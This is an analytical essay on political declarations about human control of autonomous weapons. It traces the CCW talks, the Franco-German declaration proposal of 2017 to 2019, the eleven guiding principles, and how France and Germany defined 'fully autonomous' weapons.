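# Political declarations on human control of autonomous weapons, and what "fully autonomous" leaves out

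## Political declarations, autonomous weapons and three meanings of "fully autonomous"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats often add the word "lethal" and shorten the phrase to LAWS. Some weapons of this kind are decades old. UNODA, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts mines among the weapons with autonomous functions, because a mine triggers itself once someone has armed it. It also lists missile defences, sentry systems and loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that wait over an area until a target appears and then attack it. A weapon can do all this using fixed rules, without artificial intelligence, though AI can extend what it does.

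International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians (distinction), to hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take precautions. People have to make those judgments and answer for them, and it is unclear how they can when a machine picked the target. Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but some of the leading military powers do not. Since 2017, governments have repeatedly turned to a milder option, political declarations affirming that humans must control these weapons and answer for their use. How much a declaration covers depends on how its drafters define the weapon. One against "fully autonomous" weapons might cover missile defences that have been in service for years, or nothing that any army owns.

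### How a political declaration differs from a treaty

Human Rights Watch (2019) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic studied earlier declarations on armed conflict. They define these as documents "in which states commit to achieving political goals through individual and coordinated action". Most start with an introduction that sets out the problem and cites existing law, followed by a general pledge and then narrower pledges on things like practical measures, help for victims and further meetings. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy organisation that also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

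The verb in the general pledge matters a good deal. When states were preparing a declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, Human Rights Watch wanted them to "stop" using those with wide-area effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed "avoid", which would create a presumption against such use, though a state could rebut it by showing it had taken enough care. Narrower pledges can be quite exact. In a 2006 declaration presented at a weapons conference in Geneva, states promised not to use undetectable anti-vehicle mines outside marked perimeters.

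A treaty creates legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is a treaty if states or international organisations conclude it in writing, under international law, and intend it to bind them. A protocol is usually a treaty too. The kind relevant to weapons adds specific obligations to a broader "framework" convention, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on ozone-destroying chemicals to an earlier convention on the ozone layer. A set of agreed principles is looser than any of these, because a conference or group of experts can settle on guidance without any state pledging anything in its own name. The Safe Schools Declaration of 2015 illustrates the difference between a declaration and a set of principles. It lists commitments by states and welcomes separate, non-binding guidelines on keeping armies out of schools.

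A document's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but states adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without meaning to bind themselves, though parts of it may since have become customary law. Drafters therefore use wording to show whether they intend a document to be binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to write "should" where a treaty would have "shall", to call the states "participants" instead of "parties", and not to mention "entry into force". It also acknowledges that non-binding documents may carry "significant moral or political weight".

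International bodies and conferences commonly draft declarations, and states do not sign and ratify them as they would a treaty, according to Justice Canada, the Canadian justice ministry. For example, Ireland led the talks on the explosive weapons declaration, diplomats finished the text in Geneva in June 2022, and 82 countries had endorsed it around the time of a ceremony in Dublin that November, as the Arms Control Association's *Explosive Weapons Declaration Endorsed* (2022) reported.

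The United States followed a shorter process for its own declaration on military AI. It developed the text itself, presented it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and then gathered endorsements. It had 32 by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Endorsing states take on modest commitments. According to the State Department, as reported in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, they publicly commit to the listed practices, apply them when they develop or deploy AI, and promote them to other countries.

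A government that would oppose a treaty might accept a political declaration because breaking the pledge breaks no new law, no parliament has to ratify it, and the wording can follow what the armed forces already do. If the technology or the government changes, there is no treaty to amend or leave. An older Acronym Institute paper comparing formal and informal arms control treats inflexibility as the traditional complaint about treaties. States that do want a treaty may also endorse a declaration as a first step. Human Rights Watch expects a strong general pledge to influence even the states that stay out, by attaching stigma to the practice, but this claim about how states behave needs its own evidence.

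### The convention in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention with five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. Under its mandate (CCW, 2025), the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, so it could be a treaty or a declaration. Italy's disarmament delegation (2026) reported that the group agreed on its elements on the night of 4 September 2026, under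 a Dutch chair.

The need for consensus weakened the wording that November, when the parties met to decide on the next step. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by half past three on the last night "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "protocol" had become "instrument", because Russia would accept nothing firmer. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted the treaty, but the news agency account of the outcome is the same. A political declaration made outside the CCW avoids this problem because a state that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it while the others go ahead.

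### Where a person can act in an attack

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to hunt for air-defence radars. Its sensor detects a signal, and its software identifies the source as a certain type of radar by comparing the signal with a stored profile. If there are two such radars in the area, the munition selects one. It then engages the target by diving and exploding. Diplomats call identifying, selecting and engaging the "critical functions" of a weapon.

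A person can act at several points. Before launch, a commander can set the type of target, the area and the length of the search. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) treats such limits as one component of "meaningful human control", along with an operator who understands the system and can step in. During the flight, the munition can send back a picture and wait for someone to approve the strike. Or it can go ahead without approval while an operator watches, who can still abort the strike after the munition has selected a target.

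Limits set before launch take no account of what happens afterwards, such as a family sheltering beside the radar an hour later. An approval requirement and a power to abort both let a person look at the specific target just before an attack, but they have opposite defaults. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming and does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while one that the operator can only abort goes ahead.

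Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out a common shorthand for degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input or interaction.

The shorthand is handy, but Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, pressed on a weakness in it when interviewed for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016). Humans always decide to use a weapon. Nobody expects an aircraft to leave its hangar and go to war on its own initiative, a scenario the British defence ministry calls the "empty hangar problem". If that first decision is enough to put a human "in the loop", then every weapon has a human in the loop, and the phrase hides whatever difficulty there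 was.

Even the names of the steps cause problems. Roff also asked whether "select" in the American definition means "detect". The GGE on LAWS's provisionally agreed draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that "identify" might narrow the class of weapons covered. A government could argue that a mine which explodes under a certain weight has not identified anything, or that the people who loaded a target's profile before launch did the identifying and the machine only found a match.

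### Three meanings, and one munition

"Fully autonomous" has no settled meaning, and UNODA notes that there is no agreed definition of LAWS either. Three readings of the phrase recur, one based on the tasks the weapon performs, one on the people around it, and one on how intelligent it is.

On the broadest reading, a weapon is fully autonomous if, after activation, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US defence department uses this definition for an "autonomous weapon system", without the word "fully". Its definition, which Conn quotes, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Red Cross also focuses on tasks, specifically whether the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, whatever people do before or around the attack.

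A narrower reading requires that no human supervises or commands the weapon. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, uses language close to this when he calls for a ban on systems that function "without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with humanitarian law, although he also wants states to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Which weapons this reading covers depends on what counts as control. At the GGE's first meeting, the United States and others argued that humans will always program the weapon, choose its types of target and decide when to deploy it, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies brief *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*. No weapon fits the narrower reading if all of those actions count as control, but if only supervision during the attack counts, the reading covers any munition that loses contact with its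 crew after launch and keeps searching for targets.

Under the most demanding meaning, a fully autonomous weapon must understand a commander's intent or set its own goals. Britain's defence ministry adopted a definition of this kind, which requires a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Roff's data from 2016 suggest that few weapons would have qualified then. She coded 284 weapons from the five largest arms exporters on about 20 capabilities. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and on finding targets, but few, if any, could set goals or plan. Roff already expected newer systems to need more of these abilities, and software that turns a written instruction into a plan has since become common, so more weapons may come to qualify.

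The answers differ widely for the radar-hunting munition. According to UNODA's description of loitering munitions, either an operator on the ground or onboard sensors can find the target. Suppose the crew can choose between these two methods and can also decide whether to keep a radio link after launch.

| How the crew uses the munition | Selects and attacks without further intervention? | No human supervises or commands it? | Understands intent or sets its own goals? |
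|---|---|---|---|
| An operator finds the radar on a screen and orders the strike | No | No | No |
| Onboard sensors find the radar and the munition attacks; an operator watches and can abort | Yes | No | No |
| The commander sets target type, area and time; after launch there is no link, and the munition finds and attacks a radar | Yes | Depends on whether orders given before launch count as command | No |

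The airframe and the warhead are the same in every row. A government that promised never to use fully autonomous weapons could fly the munition in all three ways if by "fully autonomous" it meant machines that understand intent. If it meant weapons that attack without further intervention, an operator would have to order each strike. If it used the definition based on supervision and command, the munition could attack while an operator watched, but lawyers could dispute whether it could attack without a link to an operator.

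### Who meant what

Human Rights Watch popularised the term "fully autonomous weapons" in 2012. It used the term broadly, to cover both weapons with the human out of the loop and those with a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, agreed that oversight would be worthless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch (2013) kept the same usage in a briefing paper on the US directive. By 2016 it was describing these as weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks".

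The 2012 report used the term less broadly than its definition suggests, though. It also stated that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" and treated the automatic defences then in service as precursors. So a missile defence that selected and shot down its own targets, with an operator who could barely intervene, fitted the definition fairly well but did not count as fully autonomous. Campaigners were asking for a pre-emptive ban on a future weapon, which made it easier for governments to agree that the weapon did not yet exist while disagreeing, mostly unnoticed, about which weapon they meant.

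Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that LAWS was the CCW states' "term for these weapons", which assumed more agreement than there was. DIIS found that when the GGE met a year later, it spent most of the five days arguing over how to define autonomy. Britain's definition required a machine that understands intent, and France, Germany and China have also used narrow definitions. A campaigner and a British diplomat could therefore both sincerely condemn fully autonomous weapons and mean different things. The campaigner's meaning would include a weapon whose operator has two seconds and a single button, while the diplomat would be renouncing a machine that no army had. DIIS complained that a narrow definition of this kind pushes the debate far into the future and leaves out the weapons already in use or on the way.

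Human Rights Watch has since dropped the word "fully". Its 2025 report uses the term "autonomous weapons systems" for weapons that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing, and lists Israel's Iron Dome, the American Phalanx gun and loitering munitions as existing systems with varying degrees of autonomy. The organization wants a treaty that covers all such systems, bans those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulates the rest. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. It shifts the debate from which weapons a treaty should cover to which of those it should ban.

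## The Franco-German proposal for a political declaration, 2017 to 2019

At the GGE's first meeting, in November 2017, France and Germany argued that it was too early to ban autonomous weapons. They instead proposed a political declaration, a code of conduct that would be politically but not legally binding, and a body of technical experts within the CCW (Acheson, 2017, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*). According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the two governments wanted the declaration and the code within a year. Both accounts come from campaigners for a treaty. Ray Acheson monitored the talks for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

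Diplomats usually call the Franco-German text a "non-paper", meaning a document that a government circulates informally to start a discussion, although Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes it among the official working papers. Delegates had little time to consider it. The group met for only five of its ten planned days in 2017 because some members had not paid their dues, which left the convention short of money (Davis and Verbruggen, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*).

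### Control, accountability and review

The GGE's chair, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, described the proposed declaration in a summary of the next session, in April 2018. He mentioned principles on human control over the use of force and on human accountability, together with "elements of transparency and technology review". *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the passage.

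France told the 2017 meeting in Geneva that humans must be able to take the final decision to use lethal force, and Germany agreed that decisions over life and death need human control. But a commander might claim to have taken the final decision just by launching the weapon. Switzerland, which liked the proposal, thought states could use the declaration to commit themselves to "a certain level" of human control, so the level was apparently still open.

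States agreed more easily on accountability. Belgium, another supporter, wanted them to declare that people bear the ultimate responsibility for choosing the means of war, because humanitarian law is addressed to people. By August 2018 the whole GGE accepted that humans must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. It was much less clear how to hold them accountable, and a declaration would not have settled that dispute. Argentina doubted that commanders could understand a weapon's programming well enough to be criminally liable for using it, and feared that responsibility would be spread so thinly that nobody would be held accountable. Britain maintained that commanders and operators are responsible.

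The review element builds on a duty that many states already have under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review. France and Germany wanted more openness about these reviews, as did Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Austria objected that the article "does not really create a common clear standard", and Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, asked how a review could establish that a weapon is lawful if it keeps learning afterwards. More openness would partly meet Austria's complaint, since governments could at least compare their methods, but it would do little to resolve the problem of weapons that keep learning.

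### Why Paris and Berlin preferred a declaration

The case for a declaration rested on the CCW's consensus rule. Any state could block a ban, and Britain, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States all opposed one in 2017, but a declaration would commit them to less. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the German research institute SWP, Dahlmann and Dickow expected the rule to lead to a compromise and thought the Franco-German declaration could be it. States could lay down principles such as human control and then work out how to apply them. Some supporters hoped the declaration would lead to something firmer, and Bulgaria called it an "important interim step".

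Germany had its own reasons for the proposal. The parties that formed its government in early 2018 wrote in their coalition agreement that they rejected autonomous weapons "devoid of human control" and wanted them outlawed worldwide, but France would not support a full ban and Germany wanted a joint position with France. Germany was also drafting a national AI strategy and may have been wary of limiting its options. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the result as "a position aimed at pleasing everyone".

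The coalition agreement came a few months after the proposal, so it cannot explain why Germany made it. But in the agreement the government promised to work for a worldwide ban, which helps explain why Germany went on presenting the declaration as a first step.

French officials argued that one "cannot ban something that does not exist", and that autonomous weapons might prove more accurate than weapons under human control. Yet President Emmanuel Macron told *Wired* in March 2018 that he was "dead against" trusting machines to kill without human intervention. He said that somebody has to be responsible, so a human should make "the go or no-go decision".

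### The campaign's letter to France

On 3 April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) compared these statements in a letter to Florence Parly, the French armed forces minister. Parly had just announced a research programme with the manufacturers Dassault Aviation and Thales on AI for combat aircraft, and had promised to keep a human element in the decision loop. The campaign asked how the resulting aircraft would stay under meaningful human control when identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It also did not understand why a government that felt so strongly about human control refused to make it law. It called the declaration and the code "ineffective half-measures" and suspected France and Germany of wanting "to be seen as doing 'something'".

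This is a fair complaint about France's priorities, but France was not contradicting itself. A government can hold a principle firmly and still doubt that the countries that matter most would sign a law based on it. At the GGE session that opened six days later, France joined Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States in rejecting negotiations on new law, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* records.

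Wareham, who signed the letter, quoted the line about banning what does not exist but did not answer it there. Wareham answered it in a report on the November meeting, which mentions that the CCW's members pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. At the meeting, Egypt had said that states did not need to define those lasers before banning them, and Algeria had added that the ban did not affect the civilian laser industry.

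So "cannot" is wrong, but a weaker version of the French argument still holds, because a laser designed to blind people is easier to describe in advance than a degree of independence that might appear in a missile, a drone or a sentry gun. A declaration has the same problem, since France wanted states to make a political promise about weapons that, in its own view, did not exist yet. The only advantage France could claim for the promise was that states would find it easier to revise than a treaty.

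Some governments that wanted a treaty were open to the proposal. Brazil was prepared to consider a declaration if it helped to produce a definition and a commitment to humanitarian law. Algeria wanted a binding protocol first and voluntary measures afterwards. Cuba distrusted the technical committee because its membership would be limited, and Brazil shared that worry. China asked for "fundamental solutions" and not "interim placebos". The Nobel Women's Initiative, a campaign group, had a more serious objection, which was that the code of conduct might make it respectable to develop autonomous weapons.

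### A rival proposal, and governments that wanted neither

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile made a concrete proposal for a treaty, asking the CCW for a mandate to negotiate "a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control" when autonomous weapons select and attack targets. Austria argued that without a clear international norm, each state would interpret for itself what was acceptable. A declaration on human control would leave the same problem if it did not specify how much control was enough.

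Human Rights Watch (2018) and most governments that spoke backed the mandate and wanted negotiations to begin in 2019. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, reported that a vast majority supported a binding instrument, but that the United States and Russia had said they would reject a mandate to negotiate one. The session ended at 1:15 a.m. on a Saturday, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the delegates agreed only to keep discussing the options.

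The treaty's main opponents did not want a declaration either. In 2017 the United States had declined to support one "at this time", and Wareham had listed it with Britain, Israel and Russia as strongly opposed even to discussing politically binding measures. Kayser and Beck report that in August 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States still thought it too early for any concrete step. The declaration's main advantage over a treaty was supposed to be that such governments could accept it. But the consensus rule let them reject both, so they did not need to accept a declaration to avoid a treaty.

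Support for the declaration came mostly from governments that took a middle position. In 2018, for example, Belgium's parliament called for a ban, while its government told the GGE that the Franco-German options were the most realistic way forward and did not rule out a legal instrument later.

Frank Sauer, a German specialist who attended the August talks with a group of experts campaigning for a ban, told ECFR that the declaration was "a good first step", but that some countries might sign it to make it the last. Estonia's position the following year shows how that could happen. *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck 2019) reports that Estonia supported something along the lines of a political declaration and was not convinced that a new binding instrument was needed. Belgium was asking for "a strong political declaration, and/or a dedicated legal instrument". Both governments could have endorsed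 the same text, even if Belgium saw it as a first step and Estonia considered it sufficient.

### The eleven guiding principles

In August 2018 the GGE did manage to agree on ten "possible guiding principles". It added another in 2019, and the CCW's members adopted the full list that November. Dahlmann and Dickow saw the 2018 version as a cautious first attempt that left room for a declaration, and Bulgaria suggested building the principles into one. Four of the eleven deal with control, accountability and review:

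- Principle (b): humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should consider this over a weapon's whole life cycle.
- Principle (c), the one added in 2019: "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. It can take various forms and happen at various stages, and how much of it a weapon needs depends on things like the operational context and what the weapon can do.
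- Principle (d): states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".
- Principle (e): states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, in line with their existing obligations.

The GGE's principles kept accountability and review from the Franco-German proposal more or less intact, but human control appears only in principle (d), as part of a chain of command. Gill had summarised a proposal about the necessity of human control, but the GGE settled on human-machine interaction, which could mean approving a strike or writing the software years earlier.

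Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, went through the list line by line in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). He thought principle (c) useful, but "only as a placeholder". The phrase "operational context" could mean a specific operation, or only that a navy will use the weapon at sea. Moyes saw no value in principle (e), which repeats a duty that states already had under a treaty.

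Moyes's best point is that a commander can be accountable for a weapon, because of a place in the chain of command, without being reasonably responsible for what it did, if the armed forces have authorised it to operate with too much freedom. Suppose a commander's superiors approve a munition to search a whole province for radars for a full day with no radio link, and it hits a weather station. Under principle (d), someone in the chain of command is accountable for the strike, but none of the eleven principles limits how large an area the munition may search or for how long.

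### The ministers' declaration of September 2019

On 26 September 2019, foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a political declaration on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in New York. They were meeting as the Alliance for Multilateralism, an initiative that France and Germany had led in support of a rules-based international order.

The declaration is four short paragraphs with the eleven principles attached. In it the ministers of the Alliance for Multilateralism "call on" and "encourage" states to pay attention to the challenges of "future weapons systems containing autonomous functions", to contribute to the GGE's work on a framework, and to promote the principles around the world and develop them further. The ministers promise nothing about their own weapons.

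The ministers also wrote that the production, use and transfer of such weapons must be grounded in international law and "state-control". That wording is odd given how the proposal began, because a state can firmly control a weapon while no person supervises its attacks. The ministers relied on the attached principles for anything about human beings.

Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) partly welcomed the declaration, in which such senior politicians jointly acknowledged the problem for the first time. Wareham called it "yet another step" towards an inevitable treaty. But Human Rights Watch also found it unambitious and ambiguous. The ministers had endorsed the GGE's goal of a "normative framework", which some governments took to mean a new treaty and others took to mean guidelines that would leave the law unchanged.

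Article 36 was less generous, pointing out that France and Germany had put principles the GGE had already agreed under a new heading. The two countries could now claim to have kept their word about working for a political declaration. The backing of foreign ministers may have been worth something, but the declaration contains few if any commitments that states did not already have.

### Stepping stone or diversion

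France and Germany returned to the subject in September 2021 with their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies*. They based it on the eleven principles and, citing their 2017 non-paper, again called for a committee of technical experts. The committee would follow the technology, and states could use it to exchange information on weapons reviews. The outline no longer mentioned a code of conduct by name, but its list of measures for states to carry out domestically served much the same purpose.

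The outline is much firmer than anything from 2017 to 2019. States would commit not to develop, acquire or use "fully autonomous" lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. For other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, human control would require commanders to understand how the weapon behaves and to set its objective, its types of target and its limits in time and space. A human would also have to approve any substantial change to the mission. For accountability, France and Germany wanted reviews after an attack, investigations of credible allegations and, where appropriate, prosecutions.

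The proposal includes some generous exceptions. Operators should be able to switch the weapon off "unless technically not feasible", which seems to exempt a munition with no radio link, where the ability to intervene matters most. France and Germany also did not specify whether the commitments would be legally binding. Still, the approach attracted other governments, and in 2022 France and Germany submitted a joint *Working paper* with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

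It is hard to support the charge that the declaration diverted states from negotiating a treaty in the CCW itself. The United States and Russia had said that they would reject a negotiating mandate, and one objection was enough to block it. Even if France and Germany had withdrawn their proposal in 2018, the treaty talks would not have started.

The charge is more plausible in Europe. The declaration gave governments under pressure at home, like Germany's and Belgium's, something to support short of a ban. Without it, more of them might have joined Austria in backing one, and a large enough group could have negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, as states had already done with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This is speculation, and France at least showed no sign of wanting to leave the CCW process. France's *Working Paper* (2024) still maintained that the process offered the best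 chance of an effective framework.

The proposal did poorly at first as a step toward a treaty. It did not win over the treaty's opponents, the GGE left out most of the proposal's content on human control, and the ministers' declaration added almost nothing. The proposal looks more successful by 2021, when two governments that had called a prohibition premature were proposing a commitment that amounted to a prohibition. How far they had moved depends on what they meant by "fully autonomous". If they meant only weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command, and hardly any weapons do, they were offering to give up very little.

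## How France and Germany defined the weapons their proposal was about

In November 2017, at the meeting where France and Germany proposed the declaration, France told the GGE that lethal autonomous weapons were weapons with no human supervision once activated. Acheson recorded that France also argued the term covered only future technology. These claims were hard to reconcile, because Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, could already find and attack targets on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a German working paper from the Federal Academy for Security Policy, gives Harpy as an example of a weapon that already counts as fully autonomous, at least for that limited purpose, if the test is whether software selects and engages targets without human control.

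France held to its view in April 2018, telling the GGE that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and that it preferred to start by listing what they were not, such as automated weapons and existing remote-controlled ones. The title of Pytlak's *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (2018) comes from a Chinese remark that some delegations were discussing unicorns and others zebras and donkeys.

By August 2019 France had found wording that fitted its claim better. Lethal autonomous weapons now had to be "capable of defining or altering the framework of their mission, without human validation", and to use lethal force "without any form of human control or oversight". The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) gives this wording. Harpy does not meet the new condition about the mission, because it hunts the radars its crew sent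 it to hunt and does not change its own mission. The 2019 wording left out a munition that flies without a radio link, which the 2017 wording had seemed to cover.

France's 2021 paper for the GGE, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development*, divided autonomous weapons into two classes. One class, "fully" autonomous weapons, can act with no human supervising them and without depending on a chain of command. They set their own objectives, or change their original programme or mission without a human validating the change. France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use these weapons.

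France describes "partially" autonomous weapons as those to which commanders can assign tasks such as identifying, intercepting and engaging targets, "within a specific framework of action". This description also covers weapons that select and attack targets unaided, which the US defence department would call autonomous. The name is misleading because it suggests that the weapons need human permission to fire. France would permit partially autonomous weapons under conditions.

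### Where the ethics committee drew the line

France based its 2021 paper on the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion, which the armed forces minister had requested in January 2020. The committee classifies weapons by whether they can leave the limits their commanders have given them. A fully autonomous weapon is "programmed to be capable of changing its own rules of operation", particularly its rules for engaging targets, and can act even if no human commander has assessed the situation. A partially autonomous weapon works within limits of time and space and has safeguards against failure and misuse. Only the chain of command may change its targets during a mission, and the weapon may not give another weapon a task outside the original limits.

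The armed forces ministry used much the same test in its response. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, the ministry condemned weapons that could change their rules for using lethal force beyond the initial framework. In July 2020, a French parliamentary fact-finding mission had defined these weapons more broadly, as able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The committee quoted that definition but adopted its own.

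Some experts told the committee, or had argued elsewhere, that a weapon that changes its own rules is a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to make the change. The committee partly agreed, and insisted that people write all of a system's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". But if every departure from the rules follows from another rule that somebody wrote, full and partial autonomy differ only in how much freedom the programmers allowed.

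Machine learning makes the line even harder to apply. The committee warned that a weapon that learns during a mission might behave outside its intended limits. But it did not rule out such learning and asked only that the armed forces specify the conditions for it.

The committee also conceded that commanders might accept overriding a weapon's specifications when it occasionally offered an operational advantage. It therefore wanted the line to depend on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use. In an emergency, the weapon should alert the chain of command, which must explicitly approve any new limits. This keeps a person involved as long as the weapon can still communicate with the chain of command.

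A second boundary separates partially autonomous weapons from "automated" ones. It may matter more in practice, because France's 2021 framework would not apply to automated weapons at all. The committee classed naval mines as automated because a mine is a simple mechanism with a main sensor and one principal reaction. It never assigned a class to Phalanx, the American naval gun that detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention, although it mentioned Phalanx when discussing who would be responsible if a partially autonomous weapon destroyed a friendly aircraft. France's conditions on reviews, testing and training apply to Phalanx if it is partially autonomous, but not if it is automated.

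### Germany adds learning and self-awareness

German politicians defined the weapons by the absence of a human decision. Dahlmann and Dickow report that in 2013 the governing parties promised to work for a ban on fully automated weapons that "exclude humans from the decision" to use force. At the GGE in April 2018, according to Pytlak, Germany said that it did not intend to develop or acquire weapons that completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their deployment against individuals. Because of the words "completely" and "against individuals", the pledge does not cover a munition that a commander launches or a weapon used against a radar.

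Germany's definition at the same session was narrower. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, written evidence for a subcommittee of the German parliament, translated it and objected to several of its conditions. Each condition removes more weapons:

- The weapon's main purpose must be to kill or otherwise harm people. This leaves out the radar-hunting munition and missile defences. Altmann pointed out that it also leaves out weapons aimed at objects with people inside them, which would include a missile that sinks a ship.
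- It must perceive, reason, decide, act and evaluate in complete independence from human interaction or control. A weapon whose operator can abort an attack does not qualify, and one whose commander chose the type of target beforehand may not either.
- It must learn. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line is not autonomous in this sense if it follows fixed rules, even if nobody is watching it.
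- It must be able to develop self-awareness, which Germany called an indispensable attribute along with learning. Altmann expected AI to lack self-awareness in the proper sense for a long time, so the condition would put off the arrival of autonomous weapons indefinitely.

A more charitable reading of "self-awareness" comes from the German defence ministry's 2014 definition, which required a weapon to perceive its own internal state. A drone does that when it checks its battery, so the condition excluded very little if German diplomats meant only this. Altmann's main objection would still stand, because the other conditions exclude so much. Altmann thought that within five to ten years armies could deploy many weapons that selected and attacked targets but could not learn, and that these weapons most needed a ban.

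It is a little uncertain how official Germany's definition was. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote in March 2019 that Germany had no working definition, but in October the defence ministry told Altmann that its 2014 text still applied. That text was a draft, so Dahlmann and Dickow may have meant that the government had never formally adopted a definition.

Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019) quotes Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, telling a conference that killer robots completely beyond human control were "already a shockingly real prospect today". Self-aware weapons were not a real prospect in 2019, so Maas must have had something more ordinary in mind than the weapon German diplomats had defined in Geneva a year earlier, or else he was exaggerating.

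When the CCW's members adopted the eleven guiding principles that November, the German Federal Foreign Office presented them as principles on "the use of fully autonomous weapons systems" in the title of its press release, *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019). The principles do not contain the words "fully autonomous". The title was also odd because the ministry wrote in the same press release that it wanted a worldwide ban on these weapons, and a state does not need rules for using a weapon it wants to ban. In 2021, France argued instead that fully autonomous weapons would contradict the principles.

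In 2020 the German Federal Foreign Office said it wanted to ban "fully automated" weapons that operate entirely outside human control. The defence ministry uses that term for weapons that follow fixed rules and therefore are not autonomous. The Foreign Office's wording was probably loose drafting or translation, but anyone who relied on its announcements would have thought Germany wanted to ban far more than its own definition covered. Rubner (2020) reported in *Diplomats vs. Robots* that a researcher at another parliamentary hearing had criticised the defence ministry's definition as too narrow.

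Germany then shifted to supporting France's 2021 definition, according to SWP (2022), the research institute where Dahlmann and Dickow worked. The paper that the two countries submitted with five other European states in 2022 does not include learning or self-awareness as a condition.

### What France asks of the weapons it permits

For partially autonomous weapons, France wanted humans to do the following in every case:

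- define and validate the rules of use and the rules of engagement;
- set a precise framework for the weapon's mission;
- make the critical decisions over the use of force.

States would also have to review each weapon's legality throughout its life, test its reliability, train everyone involved in using it and maintain a chain of responsibility.

France did not specify which decisions are critical, although the requirement on critical decisions sounds like the strictest of the three. They need not include the decision to hit a particular target, because France allows commanders to assign engagement to the weapon. If the critical decision is the decision to launch the weapon, the requirement adds little to the other two. Launching might also have counted as the "final decision" that France reserved for humans in 2017.

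Much then depends on how precise the mission framework has to be. The ethics committee had included limits of time and space in its definition of a partially autonomous weapon, but France's 2021 paper mentions only "a specific framework of action". In 2022, the seven European states included limits of both kinds but allowed them to vary with the situation.

### Would any army want a fully autonomous weapon?

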